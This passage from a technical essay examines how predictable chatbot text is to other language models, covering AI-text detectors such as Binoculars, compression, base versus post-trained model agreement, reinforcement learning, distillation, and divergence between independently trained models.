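The predictor in these experiments usually sees a chatbot's reply without the request behind it, which can make the reply look more surprising than it is. GPT-4's sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist are an example.

The mixture bound also applies to a missing request, with possible requests in place of possible writers. If an ideal predictor gives the actual request a probability of P, not seeing the request adds at most log2(1/P) bits to the loss on the whole reply. If the capybara request takes 16 tokens at 5 bits each, that limit is 80 bits, which is at most 0.6 bits per token over a reply of 130 tokens and 0.08 over 1,000 tokens. An extra 0.6 bits per token would be enough to cancel most of the gaps in the table. Real predictors such as GPT-2 can do worse than the bound, because they may not treat a bare paragraph as a reply to a request.

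This problem is more serious in the rewriting experiments. GPT-5.4 had the full original story in its context, which fixed the events, the names and much of the wording, but GPT-2 scored the rewrite without that context. A fair test of how well GPT-2 predicts GPT-5.4's output would give GPT-2 the same story and instruction. Question-and-answer collections are more balanced in this respect, because Baidya and colleagues removed the question from both the human and the machine answers.

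### How Binoculars corrects for the context

Hans and colleagues designed their detector, Binoculars, to work when the prompt is missing. It compares the loss on a text with the loss expected on text that a language model would write in the same context. The main version uses the base model Falcon-7B and its post-trained counterpart, Falcon-7B-Instruct.

The calculation starts with the average loss of Falcon-7B-Instruct on the actual tokens, which is the logarithm of its perplexity. At each position, both models also give a probability to every token in their shared vocabulary. For each possible token, the program multiplies base Falcon's probability by the loss that Falcon-7B-Instruct would have on that token, and adds up the results. The average of these sums over the text is the logarithm of the *cross-perplexity*. Writing b for the probabilities of the base model and f for those of the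 Instruct version, the score is

B = Σ_i log(1/f(x_i)) / Σ_i Σ_x b_i(x) · log(1/f_i(x))

where x_i is the token that actually appears at position i. The numerator is the loss that occurred. The denominator is the loss Falcon-7B-Instruct would expect to have if base Falcon chose each next token.

Suppose base Falcon gives three words at some position the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the Instruct version gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The Instruct version's losses on the three words are 0.74, 1.74 and 3.32 bits, and weighting them by base Falcon's probabilities gives an expected loss of 1.55 bits. A writer whose choices follow base Falcon's probabilities would have an average score of 1. A chatbot that uses the words with probabilities 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 would have an average loss of 1.02 bits and a score of 0.65.

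Hans and colleagues classify a text as machine-written if its score is below 0.901. Human text averages about 1, and strings of random tokens average about 1.35. Falcon-7B-Instruct therefore predicts human text about as well as it would predict text sampled from base Falcon, and it predicts chatbot text better. Low scores are more specific evidence than low perplexity, because they show that chatbots produce words to which the Falcon models assign high probability in a given context, and do so more consistently than a base model sampling at temperature 1.

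The capybara passage has a log-perplexity of 2.20 and a Binoculars score of 0.73, so the expected loss in the denominator must be about 3.0. The passage is hard to predict, but a model's own continuation would be expected to be even harder. Dividing by the expected loss only partly corrects for this difficulty. When the word "capybara" first appears without warning, it raises the numerator but not the denominator at that position, because the denominator depends on the models' predictions before the word appears. The expected loss rises afterwards, when the strange context makes both models' predictions less certain.

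Binoculars, which uses Falcon's predictions, also detects text from models that have no direct connection with Falcon. On a large collection of replies to varied instructions, it labelled 92% of GPT-3's replies and 90% of GPT-4's as machine-written. Asking Llama-2-13B to write like a pirate lowered the detection rate by only one percentage point. Hans and colleagues suggest that the method works because modern language models have nearly identical components and probably learned from similar web data, but their experiments did not test that explanation. Successful detection also doesn't show how close Falcon's probabilities are to GPT-4's, because the detector only needs the chatbot's words to be more likely than expected, which can be true even when Falcon's excess loss is large.

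### Where the gap disappears

The gap in predictability between human and machine text depends as much on the human writing as on the machine's. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) argues that human writing has no single distribution, since genre, age, education, native language and editorial rules all affect it. People who follow strict enough conventions write text as predictable as a chatbot's.

Patent claims are an extreme case. European law requires them to be clear and concise, and drafters reuse fixed formulas. *The Perplexity Trap* (Banerjee, 2026) compared 500 granted telecommunications patents with 500 generated counterparts. At the level of claims, Binoculars labelled 78.3% of the human texts as machine-written. DetectGPT, which tests whether small changes to a text make it less probable, mislabelled 80.5%, and a faster version mislabelled 61.3%. The average for patents from three other technical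 fields was 84.6%. Replacing the small scoring models with the larger ones the detectors were published with did not solve the problem.

A high rate of false alarms could mean that human and machine claims are equally predictable, or only that a cutoff chosen for news and essays is in the wrong place for patents. Banerjee also built a classifier from seven measures of linguistic complexity. It reached 74% accuracy, 13 points higher than a classifier using only perplexity. Perplexity alone was therefore right about 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so most of the usual gap in predictability between human and machine text was gone.

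Writing in a second language can also make human text easier for models to predict. *Who Wrote This?* discusses a study by Liang and colleagues, who ran seven detectors on essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The essays that all seven labelled as AI-generated had significantly lower perplexity than the others, which is consistent with a narrower vocabulary and more familiar constructions. Hans and colleagues found no such bias in Binoculars on a different set of learners' essays, where its accuracy was 99.67% on both the original and the grammar-corrected versions. Binoculars may avoid the bias because it compares a text's loss with its expected loss, but differences between the two sets of essays could also explain the result.

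Text that a model has memorized also has low perplexity, even if a person wrote it. The US Constitution has a Binoculars score of 0.76, well within the range for machine-generated text, because it appears many times in the Falcon models' training data. Binoculars classified three of the 11 famous texts that Hans and colleagues tested as machine-generated.

The gap can also close because machine text becomes harder to predict. Binoculars often classifies machine text in languages such as Urdu as human. Hans and colleagues suspect that the Falcon models it uses are too weak in these languages, so their prediction errors would be large enough to hide the regularity of the machine text. The low perplexity of English chatbot text depends partly on how well the predictor models English.

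How predictable a text is also depends on how much of it the machine contributed. In *Classification of Human- and AI-Generated Texts* (2023), many AI-generated texts had perplexities around 25 and human texts were closer to 50, but the difference did not hold for text that the AI had rephrased. *AI vs. Human* (2023) used SciBERT, a model trained on scientific papers, as the predictor. A perplexity cutoff separated human abstracts from ChatGPT's with an F1 score, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, of 94%. Human abstracts that GPT-3 had polished had much the same distribution of perplexities as unpolished ones. Rewriting can still lower perplexity, as it did in Van Nuenen's narratives, but by very different amounts. Relative to the variation between stories, the drop for GPT-5.4 was about six times as large as the drop for Gemini.

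On the M4 dataset, Creanga and Dinu found that perplexity separated human from machine text moderately well for scientific abstracts (AUROC 0.755) and peer reviews (0.730). It did worse on text from Reddit (0.606) and how-to guides (0.559), and no better than chance on Wikipedia articles (0.497).

Their result for Binoculars is stranger, with an AUC of 0.217 and an accuracy of 50.3%. Taken literally, an AUC this far below 0.5 means that machine text usually scored as more human than human text. This may be because Bloomz's output differs from that of the chatbots Binoculars detects well. Hans and colleagues got good results on M4, but their machine text came from ChatGPT.

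A simpler explanation is that the scores may have been read in the wrong direction. A low Binoculars score indicates machine text, so a program that treats high scores as the sign of a machine will turn an AUC of 0.783 into 0.217. Creanga and Dinu do not state which direction they used or which pair of models computed the score. Baidya and colleagues had to reverse the direction of their perplexity scores to reach 0.91. In Creanga and Dinu's sample, GPT-2 predicted the machine text better on average, which makes it somewhat less likely that machine text really scored higher on Binoculars. Until someone repeats the test, the result is weak evidence that machine text can be harder to predict than a model's probabilities imply.

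### Predictors that count

An *n-gram model* predicts text without a neural network, by counting which tokens followed the last few tokens in a large corpus. Infini-gram, which Liu, Min and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes the fixed limit on context. At each position, it finds the longest ending of the text so far that occurs in the corpus and bases its prediction on the tokens that followed it there.

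On human text, infini-gram's most likely token was the actual next token 47% of the time. On machine text, the result depended on the decoding method. Greedy output matched longer stretches of the corpus than human writing did, which is why infini-gram can predict it. Temperature sampling, which adds randomness, shortened the matches and made infini-gram's top prediction correct less often. Of the three methods, nucleus sampling produced match lengths closest to those of human text. Infini-gram predicts from counts, yet its results depend on sampling settings as GPT-2's perplexity does, so the pattern is not limited to neural predictors.

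### Predictors that compress

General-purpose compression programs such as gzip also exploit predictability, but they start with no statistics about English. Gzip replaces a repeated string with a short pointer to its earlier occurrence and gives shorter codes to common symbols. The *compression ratio* is compressed size divided by original size, so more repetitive text has a lower ratio.

Measured by compression, machine text is harder to predict than human text. Creanga and Dinu found gzip ratios of 0.541 for human and 0.587 for machine text on the same 200 texts that gave GPT-2 perplexities of 40.0 and 30.2. Yusupov and colleagues used the related ZIP format on the film reviews. The human reviews had a ratio of 0.575, and the reviews from all eight generators had higher ratios, from 0.579 to 0.618.

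The two papers' measurements agree, but the papers describe their ratios in opposite ways. Creanga and Dinu treat a higher ratio as a sign of greater variety. Yusupov and colleagues write that a lower ratio indicates greater complexity and less repetition, which contradicts their own definition of the ratio as compressed length over original length.

The real conflict is between the gzip and GPT-2 results, and it probably comes from vocabulary. People repeat words more than chatbots do, especially common verbs and function words. If a story says "walked" three times, gzip can encode the second and third in few bits. If a chatbot changes them to "strolled" and "wandered", gzip needs more bits to encode the new words, while GPT-2 already assigns both a reasonable probability after "she". In Van Nuenen's rewrites, a standard measure of vocabulary diversity likewise rose by 53% on average across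 the three models, while GPT-2's perplexity fell for all of them.

Length may account for part of the gzip difference, because shorter texts offer fewer chances for repetition and so compress less well. In Creanga and Dinu's wider sample, human texts averaged 61.6 verbs and machine texts 50.2, which suggests that the machine texts were shorter. The film reviews are better evidence because the models were told to keep the original length. In those reviews, the difference was smaller for most generators.

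Compression ratio and perplexity are little related. For example, film reviews by Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1 had nearly the same compression ratio, 0.607 and 0.609, but GPT-2's perplexity was twice as high on DeepSeek-R1's reviews as on Llama-3.1-8B's.

A language model can also be used to compress text. *Arithmetic coding* stores a token to which the model gives probability q in about log2(1/q) bits, and the recipient decodes the file by running the same model. The size of the compressed file is therefore almost exactly the model's total loss on the text. Every perplexity above thus also measures how well one model can compress another's text.

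With GPT-2, the 200 M4 texts would compress to about 665 bytes per 1,000 tokens of human text and 615 bytes per 1,000 tokens of machine text. With gzip, the figures would be about 2,430 and 2,640 bytes if a token averages 4.5 characters. The GPT-2 files would be roughly a quarter of the size, and machine text would take fewer bytes than human text instead of more. These are estimates from average perplexities, and the saving depends on the recipient already having GPT-2, which is much larger than any of the texts.

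Compression could also be used to measure excess loss directly. A researcher would compress a generator's text once with the predictor and once with the generator itself, giving both models the original prompt and using the original sampling settings for the generator. On a long enough sample, the difference in file size is the excess loss. Outsiders can do this for Llama, Mistral, Phi-3 and Bloomz, whose weights are public, but for GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini they can produce only the predictor's file.

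## How well base models predict their post-trained versions

Researchers can compare a base model with its post-trained version much more closely than they can compare GPT-2 with GPT-5.4. Developers of open models often publish both versions, and the two usually split text into the same tokens. Anyone can then run both on the same answer and compare their probabilities at every position.

A base model's own post-trained version is also an easy case for it to predict. Post-training starts from a copy of the base model, so the two share their pretraining data and probably many of their errors, which lowers the excess loss. Unrelated models share less. Good results on this case therefore do not show that a base model can predict another developer's chatbot equally well, but a failure would suggest that it would also predict less closely related models poorly.

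### Ranking the chatbot's tokens

Several later studies borrow their method from *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had Llama-2-7B-chat, a post-trained chatbot, answer questions using greedy decoding. At each position in an answer, they gave the base model, Llama-2-7B, the question and the chatbot's answer up to that point, and recorded how high the base model ranked the chatbot's next token.

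Across 1,000 questions, the base model ranked 77.7% of the chatbot's tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. Two other pairs of similar size gave similar results, although developers had trained those chatbots only on example answers, without reinforcement learning.

Most of the misses had little to do with facts. Many were openings such as "Hello" and "Thank", connectives such as "However", and words of refusal or apology such as "cannot" and "sorry". Another common miss was the first piece of "Remember", which introduces a reminder at the end of an answer. But in an answer about a dog breed, the base model's top predictions included "Chihuahua" and the details of the dog's weight and length. Lin and colleagues conclude that this kind of post-training mostly teaches style, and that the knowledge in the answers comes from the base model.

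The KL divergence between the two models' probabilities also fell as the answer went on, and the base model's probability for the chatbot's token rose, in places almost to 1. The fall in divergence is more informative because the rise in probability could simply mean that the ends of answers are easier for any model to predict, whereas the divergence leaves out the chatbot's own uncertainty. Some of the decline in divergence may still come from a change in which answers are included, since only long answers have late positions.

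Replaying an answer is much easier than forecasting it, because after each miss in a replay, the base model is given the chatbot's actual token and continues from there. The base model ranks 77.7% of the chatbot's tokens first, so its top choice is wrong about once every four or five tokens. If every token had the same independent chance of a miss, the base model would have less than a 1% chance of reproducing a 20-token sentence by always taking its top choice.

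### What greedy text and ranks leave out

Greedy decoding raises a base model's measured accuracy. Chatbot users usually get sampled text, in which some tokens are not the chatbot's top choice. A base model will tend to rank those tokens lower too, so top-1 agreement should be lower on sampled text than on greedy text, even if post-training has changed nothing. For the same reason, the 77.7% is not comparable with GPT-3's 49% on human web pages, whose writers made many unlikely choices.

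Ranks also give little information about probabilities. In the earlier three-word example, the predictor and the chatbot rank the same word first, so a replay of greedy text would show perfect agreement even though the predictor's avoidable loss is 1 bit per token.

The ranks do set a minimum for the loss. A token in second or third place cannot have a probability above one half, so it costs at least 1 bit. A token in fourth place or lower cannot have a probability above one quarter and costs at least 2 bits. In the Llama-2 experiment, 14.5% of tokens were in second or third place and 7.8% were lower, so the base model's loss on the greedy answers was at least

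0.145 × 1 + 0.078 × 2 = 0.30 bits per token

The ranks don't put an upper limit on the loss. Tokens ranked fourth and ten-thousandth both count as misses, but a token ranked ten-thousandth adds at least 13 bits to the loss. A few such tokens could account for most of the excess loss in an answer that otherwise shows high agreement.

### Where the base model spreads its probability

*NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) repeated the replay with larger models and examined the base model's probabilities where the two versions' top tokens differed. It used 200 questions each from a set of school mathematics problems, a general knowledge test and a collection of open-ended instructions. On the mathematics problems, when Llama-2-70B gave its top token a probability below 0.1, its chat version had a different top token more than 90% of the time. Positions where the base model's top probability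 was below 0.5 made up 11% of the total but included over 80% of the positions where the chat version's token was outside the base model's top three.

Most of the serious misses therefore come from too little confidence rather than from confident errors. The base model spreads its probability over many openings and transitions, as it should if the writer is a person, but the chatbot uses only a few of them. This loss is avoidable because the chatbot's choices are much more predictable than the base model's probabilities imply. It is also smaller than the loss from a confident error, since a base model that gives one word a probability of 0.99 loses at least 6.6 bits if the chatbot writes anything else.

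Fei and colleagues used this pattern to make base models answer like chatbots. The large base model writes the answer, and whenever its top probability falls below a threshold, a much smaller chat model supplies the next word. The small model contributes about 10% of the tokens. On 11 benchmarks, Llama-2-70B averaged 33.8% alone and 57.9% with help from the 7-billion-parameter chat model, which averaged 42.5% alone. The full 70-billion-parameter chat model scored 56.7%. Correct answers do not have to match the chat model's wording, so these scores are weaker evidence about prediction than the replay. They do suggest that the base model can write most of an assistant's answer if another model supplies a small share of the words.

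The small chat models were also fairly good at predicting the large ones at the difficult positions, where the base model had ranked the large chat model's token below third place. Llama-2-7B-chat had that token in its top three 65% to 83% of the time, depending on the type of question. For the OLMo models, the range was 38% to 47%. These positions were selected because the base model missed them, so its score on them is zero and the comparison exaggerates the benefit of post-training. Even so, a chat model with a tenth of the parameters predicted many of the tokens that the larger base model missed.

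### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

How far a model moves from its starting point depends on the type of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to reproduce answers that usually come from people or another model. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers. In GRPO, a common version, the model writes several answers to a problem, and training makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. An answer the model would almost never write has little chance of being reinforced.

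In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) used the ranking method to measure the difference on reasoning and mathematics benchmarks. The table shows their results next to those for Llama-2. The last column gives the minimum loss on greedy text implied by the ranks, calculated as above.

| Training | Ranked first | Second or third | Fourth or lower | Minimum loss (bits per token) |
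|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B to Llama-2-7B-chat | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% | 0.30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% | 0.27 |
| GRPO | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% | 0.05 |

The starting models in *The Imitation Game* were Qwen3 and DeepSeek models that had already gone through instruction or reasoning training. They were not strictly base models, so the figures show the effect of further post-training. Supervised fine-tuning moved these models about as far as Llama-2-chat had moved from a true base model, while GRPO moved them much less. The fine-tuning data combined an open collection of mathematical solutions with reasoning that a different model, Qwen3.5-27B, had helped produce.

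The GRPO run also provides a nearly direct measurement of excess loss. While training Qwen3-8B, Zhang, Liao and colleagues tracked the KL divergence between the current model and the starting one, and its smoothed value stayed below 0.004. If they estimated the divergence in the usual way, per token on the new model's own samples and using natural logarithms, the starting model's excess loss on the new model's text was below 0.006 bits per token, or about 8 bits over an average answer of 1,330 tokens. The training included a small penalty for moving away from the starting model, which would have helped keep the figure low.

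The excess may be this small, even though the starting model did not rank 4.9% of the tokens first, because many of those positions were near ties. Suppose the starting model gives two words probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and training reverses them. The two models now rank different words first. At that position, the starting model's loss is about 1 bit on greedy text, but its excess loss on sampled text is about 0.001 bits. Greedy replay can therefore exaggerate a difference between models as well as hide one.

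*Sparse but Critical* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing all the probabilities at each position. It measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence, between base models and versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for a model trained with the DAPO method, and at more than 98% for one trained with the SimpleRL recipe. The DAPO model stayed this close even though its training had no penalty for moving away from the base. The divergence cannot exceed 1 bit at any position, so it would understate how poorly the base model predicts a token to which it assigns almost no probability.

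### Reasoning learned by reinforcement

Long reasoning is a harder test, because a model trained only on whether its final answer is correct has no direct incentive to write the way people do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested how well a base model predicts such a model's reasoning. For each of two problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, they sampled 16 solutions from Qwen2.5-7B and 16 from a version trained by reinforcement learning. They then measured the base model's perplexity on every solution, with the problem in its context. Its perplexities on the trained model's solutions closely matched the lower part of the range for its own, which means the trained model's reasoning was as easy for it to predict as the more predictable half or so of its own output.

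Two problems are weak evidence for a general claim, but *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found the same tendency across several benchmarks, using 16 solutions per problem. As training went on, the model increasingly wrote solutions with low perplexity under the base model, and the base model's original solutions became harder for the trained model to predict. We would expect this from the asymmetry of the KL divergence if training mainly removes possibilities that the base model allowed.

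Yue and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning selects among solutions the base model could already produce. Their evidence is that the trained models solve more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtake them when given many. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead after 128 attempts.

If training only selected among the base model's solutions, removing all the wrong ones and leaving the relative probabilities of the correct ones unchanged, the excess loss would be tiny. The calculation is the same as for nucleus sampling, with whole solutions in place of tokens. The excess over a solution is log2(1/s) bits, where s is the share of the base model's solutions that are correct. For a problem that the base model solves once in 10 attempts, this is 3.3 bits, or 0.0005 bits per token over 6,500 tokens. For a problem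 it solves once in 1,000 attempts, it is still only 10 bits.

Actual training changes more than this. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-4B-Base began 16 solutions to the same problem in an average of 15.6 different ways before GRPO training and 3.2 after. The trained model usually opened with "Alright, I have this problem". It used "Wait" about 5.7 times per solution, compared with 0.3 for the base model, and its solutions were twice as long, so "Wait" became roughly ten times as common per token. Such habits raise the base model's prediction loss only while they are unexpected. Even if the base model gave "Alright" a probability of one in a million, the opening would add 20 bits once, or 0.003 bits per token over a solution of this length.

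More importantly, the trained model's choices at the few positions where the models disagreed accounted for 90% of its advantage on 120 AIME problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues had the two models write solutions together, using the trained model's token where their top tokens differed and sampling from the base model everywhere else. The models disagreed at only about 4% of positions, a rate that applies to this jointly written text and not to a replay of the trained model's own solutions. The base model alone was right 10.0% of the time, the trained model 19.3% and the combination 18.4%.

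To test whether the tokens themselves mattered, and not only their positions, the researchers kept the same forced opening and rule but inserted the base model's own top token at the later disagreements. Accuracy was 14.7%. A base model can thus agree with its reasoning version on 96% of tokens but miss the ones that decide whether the answer is correct, so high agreement is little help in forecasting the answer.

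The researchers also tested whether the two models differ only in sharpness, as they would after a change of temperature, which can be corrected without extra training. They used a sampler that favors whole solutions to which the base model gives high probability. On an easier set of problems, this raised the base model's accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while the trained model reached 84.4%. On AIME, it gave no consistent improvement. These results suggest that the trained model has learned particular preferences that sharpening cannot reproduce. However, the sampler had trouble with long solutions, so a better correction of the same kind may still be possible.

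### Reasoning learned from another model

Developers can also produce a reasoning model through *distillation*, in which they train a model on solutions written by a stronger one. Yue and colleagues found that a distilled model, unlike the models trained by reinforcement learning, solved more problems than its base model even when both had many attempts. If distillation teaches a model solutions that its base model would rarely find, the base model should also predict those solutions less well.

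In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) took greedy answers to mathematics and science questions from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and ran them through Qwen2.5-1.5B. The share of tokens on which the two models disagreed fell quickly to about 0.2, as it does for ordinary chatbots, but then rose and stayed near 0.3. An instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-1.5B showed the same pattern.

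Most of the disagreement came at the beginnings of sentences, where the reasoning model often writes "Wait", "Perhaps" or "Alternatively". The disagreement rate fell from about 0.4 at the first token of a sentence to 0.15 within a few tokens, then jumped again at the start of the next sentence. With ordinary chatbots, disagreements were spread fairly evenly within sentences. A chatbot greets the user only once, but a reasoning model may continue, check its work or try another approach at each new sentence, and the predictor can get this wrong each time.

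Top-1 agreement may understate how much the predictor learns from the earlier text. Suppose "Wait" opens one sentence in ten. A predictor that has learned this frequency exactly will still rank a more common opening first and miss every "Wait", even though its loss on the word has fallen to 3.3 bits. Measuring loss by position would show whether the base model's probabilities keep improving after its top-1 agreement levels off.

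The predictor was also about 20 times smaller than the generator and was not its base model, so 0.3 is a pessimistic figure for Qwen's own 32-billion-parameter base. Size alone does not explain the result, because a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on similar data to the large model had low disagreement from the start.

### Reasoning that people cannot read

The base model would probably do worst on reasoning that no longer resembles human writing. Training that rewards only the final answer does not penalize private abbreviations, words used in odd senses or fragments of several languages, as long as the model can still use them to reach the answer. The low losses reported above come mainly from mathematical solutions in ordinary language, so they may not hold for text that a human reader could not follow.

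Text that is useless to a reader can still be easy to predict. For example, 6.7% of the AIME solutions that Zhang, Lu and colleagues sampled from their base model ended in repetition, which a predictor can usually continue with near certainty. Private shorthand should also become easier to predict with use. If a model writes "xq" whenever it means "check the previous step", the first use may add 15 or 20 bits to the base model's loss, and the tenth far less.

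The difficult case is text that keeps changing in ways the generator predicts well and the base model predicts poorly. Suppose the generator needs 2 bits per token for such passages and the base model needs 9. If these passages make up 5% of an answer, they add 0.35 bits per token to the average excess loss, about 60 times the upper limit estimated for Qwen3-8B's GRPO training. These numbers are only illustrative, but because a small share of illegible text could raise the average this much, a test should report both models' losses on illegible passages separately from the overall average.

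### What examples in the prompt can replace

A few examples in context may help a base model predict assistant text as well as extra training would. The falling divergence in the Llama-2 replays is some evidence for this. In terms of the mixture bound, examples placed before the answer give the base model some of the evidence about the writer that it would otherwise get from the start of the chatbot's answer.

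Lin and colleagues used a method called URIAL to test how much examples can achieve. It puts a fixed set of instructions and as few as three sample questions with answers before the user's question. The researchers wrote the answers in the style of a chatbot, with each one responding to the question, listing points in detail, and ending with a summary and any safety warnings.

A 2023 experiment compared answers from base models and their post-trained versions on 1,000 instructions, rating them for helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth, engagement and safety. When shown three examples, the base models Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B wrote answers that matched or surpassed those of their post-trained versions. Those versions had been through much less elaborate post-training than current chatbots.

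This is strong evidence that a prompt can make a base model write like an assistant without any change to its weights. It is weaker evidence that the base model can predict a particular chatbot's answers, because two answers can be equally clear and helpful while sharing few sentences. Three examples also cannot convey everything the chatbot learned in post-training. They may show the base model what a refusal looks like, but not which borderline requests Llama-2-chat will refuse. A direct test would measure the base model's loss on the chatbot's answers with and without the examples, then compare the reduction with the reduction from extra training.

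Examples do not always narrow the predictions, either. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Outside the Policy*, found that putting one solved mathematics problem in the prompts of reasoning models consistently raised their accuracy. It also increased the variety of their solutions more than doubling the temperature from 0.6 to 1.2 did. An example that helps a model solve problems can therefore make its predictions of another model's wording more spread out.

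For reasoning text, a one-word cue can recover part of the effect of training. When Zhang, Lu and colleagues forced Qwen3-4B-Base to begin with "Alright" and write the rest itself, its accuracy on AIME rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from reinforcement learning. Adding the next word, "I", did not improve accuracy further. They cite earlier work that describes "Alright" as a cue from Qwen3's training data, so the word may work because the base model had already seen reasoning that began this way. A base model trained only on human writing might respond to it much less.

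Most of the remaining gain came from the trained model's later choices, which the opening did not cause. The replays by Li, Yang and colleagues suggest a similar limit for prediction. Even with the reasoning model's text in its context, the small base model predicted a different token about 30% of the time, while the small model trained on similar reasoning did so far less often. Context seems able to replace much of the extra training for ordinary chatbot answers, but it replaces less for long reasoning, where the words the base model fails to predict include some that determine the answer.

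## How far apart independently trained models are

Much of the agreement between a base model and its post-trained version comes from starting with the same weights. GPT-2 and GPT-5.4 share no weights and only part of their training text. If two such models learned the same probabilities from human writing, each would have zero excess loss on text sampled from the other. Separately trained models agree on most common words but differ on rarer ones, and their post-trained versions are easy to tell apart.

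### Models that differ only in their random seed

A *random seed* is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the training texts. Two models that differ only in their seeds have the same design and learn from the same data, so they should agree about as closely as separately trained models can.

In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared independently trained models from Pythia, a family of open base models. They used five seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The test text was 4,662 tokens from the Pile, the mostly English public dataset Pythia was trained on. At each position, they gave two models the same human-written context and computed the KL divergence between their next-token probabilities. This divergence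 is one model's excess loss on a token sampled from the other.

Fehlauer and colleagues describe four phases in how the divergence between models changes during training. For the first 16 steps, the models give every token nearly the same probability, so they agree because they have learned nothing. Up to about step 256, they learn how common each token is regardless of context, and their agreement rises sharply. They then begin to use context, each in its own way, and agreement falls sharply until about step 2,000. After that, agreement slowly recovers, starting around the time the models get better at using long contexts.

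The larger models moved back together faster, while the smallest hardly did and ended training about as far apart as they had begun. The loss on human text fell throughout training, even while the models were moving apart. As in the earlier three-word examples, a model can get better at predicting human text and worse at predicting another model, because the two models' remaining errors differ.

Agreement also depends on the word. It was highest on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the", "of" and "she", and lowest on rare tokens and on nouns, adjectives and verbs. On rare tokens, the models ended training further apart than they started. The divergence was 0.013 at one position where the next token was the word fragment "ptions", and 2.87 at another where it was the fragment "LEY". When positions are ranked by divergence, the value near the middle was about 0.41, or 0.59 bits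 if these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual.

Most tokens in a chatbot's answer about mortgages are common words or the predictable ends of longer words, and two models should nearly agree on these. The models will differ more on the names and technical terms that convey much of the content.

Fehlauer and colleagues found broadly the same phases when the models had to choose between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence. They also found the last two phases in a set of BERT models, which fill in missing words instead of continuing a text. But their largest Pythia model has 410 million parameters, so applying the trend towards agreement in larger models to models the size of a modern chatbot is an extrapolation.

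### Different designs, same data

Models trained on the same text seem to make similar predictions even when their designs differ. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained 18 small models on the same web text in the same order. Six were transformers, six used Mamba and six used RWKV, a modern recurrent network. From training step 80 of 4,000 onwards, any two models' log-probabilities for words in new sentences had a correlation of at least 0.93.

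Michaelov and colleagues suggest why. Across all the models they tested, three simple quantities explained up to 98% of the variation in these log-probabilities: how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding few words in the training data, and how close its meaning is to the context. Any competent predictor has to learn these regularities, which are properties of the text and do not depend on the model's design.

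A correlation of 0.93 is compatible with considerable excess loss. Suppose the log-probabilities of words have a standard deviation of 4 bits in both models. Their values for the same word would then typically differ by 1.5 bits, which means one model assigns the word almost three times the probability that the other does. Correlation also doesn't measure differences in sharpness. Fehlauer and colleagues point out that two models that use only word frequencies, but apply different temperatures, would have nearly perfectly correlated scores despite having different probabilities.

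### A scale for the distances

Models from different families usually split text into different tokens, so their probabilities can't be compared token by token. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) instead compared the probabilities that models assign to whole passages. They report distances in bits per byte, where a byte is usually one character of English.

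| Models compared | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M with different seeds | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Before and after rounding the weights to 8 bits | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| Random pairs of the same type | 0.95 | 2.8 |
| Random pairs across all types | 2.2 | 5.3 |

A model type is a group such as Llama-2 or Mistral. The distance between models of different sizes depends on how much the sizes differ, and ranges from about 0.15 to 1.7. For example, Pythia-410M is 0.28 from the 1-billion-parameter model and 1.7 from the 6.9-billion-parameter model. For comparison, Kishino and colleagues estimate the entropy of the text at about 0.71 bits per byte. This is the lowest loss any of their models achieved, so the true entropy is probably lower.

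The way the distances in the table are estimated does not support reading them as excess loss. Under that reading, models of different types could hardly predict each other at all, since a distance of 2.2 bits per byte is three times the estimated entropy of the text.

For each model, Kishino and colleagues compute the log-probability of each of 10,000 passages from the Pile, which average 972 bytes. For a pair of models, let d_k be the difference between their log-probabilities on passage k, in natural-log units, and let d̄ be the average of these differences over all N passages. The estimated divergence for a passage is

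KL ≈ (1/2N) Σ_k (d_k − d̄)²

They divide this by the average length of a passage and convert it to bits. The formula uses only each model's total for a passage, so it doesn't matter how the models divide the passage into tokens.

The approximation is good when two models differ only slightly and their differences vary from token to token. It can be far off when one model is better than the other at a whole kind of passage. Suppose a large model predicts human text perfectly. A small model does equally well on half of the passages but needs 0.2 bits per byte more on the other half, perhaps because those contain program code. The small model's excess loss on the large model's text is then 0.1 bits per byte on average, but the formula gives 3.4. This happens because the differences within a passage are all in the same direction, so they add up to a large total, which the formula then squares.

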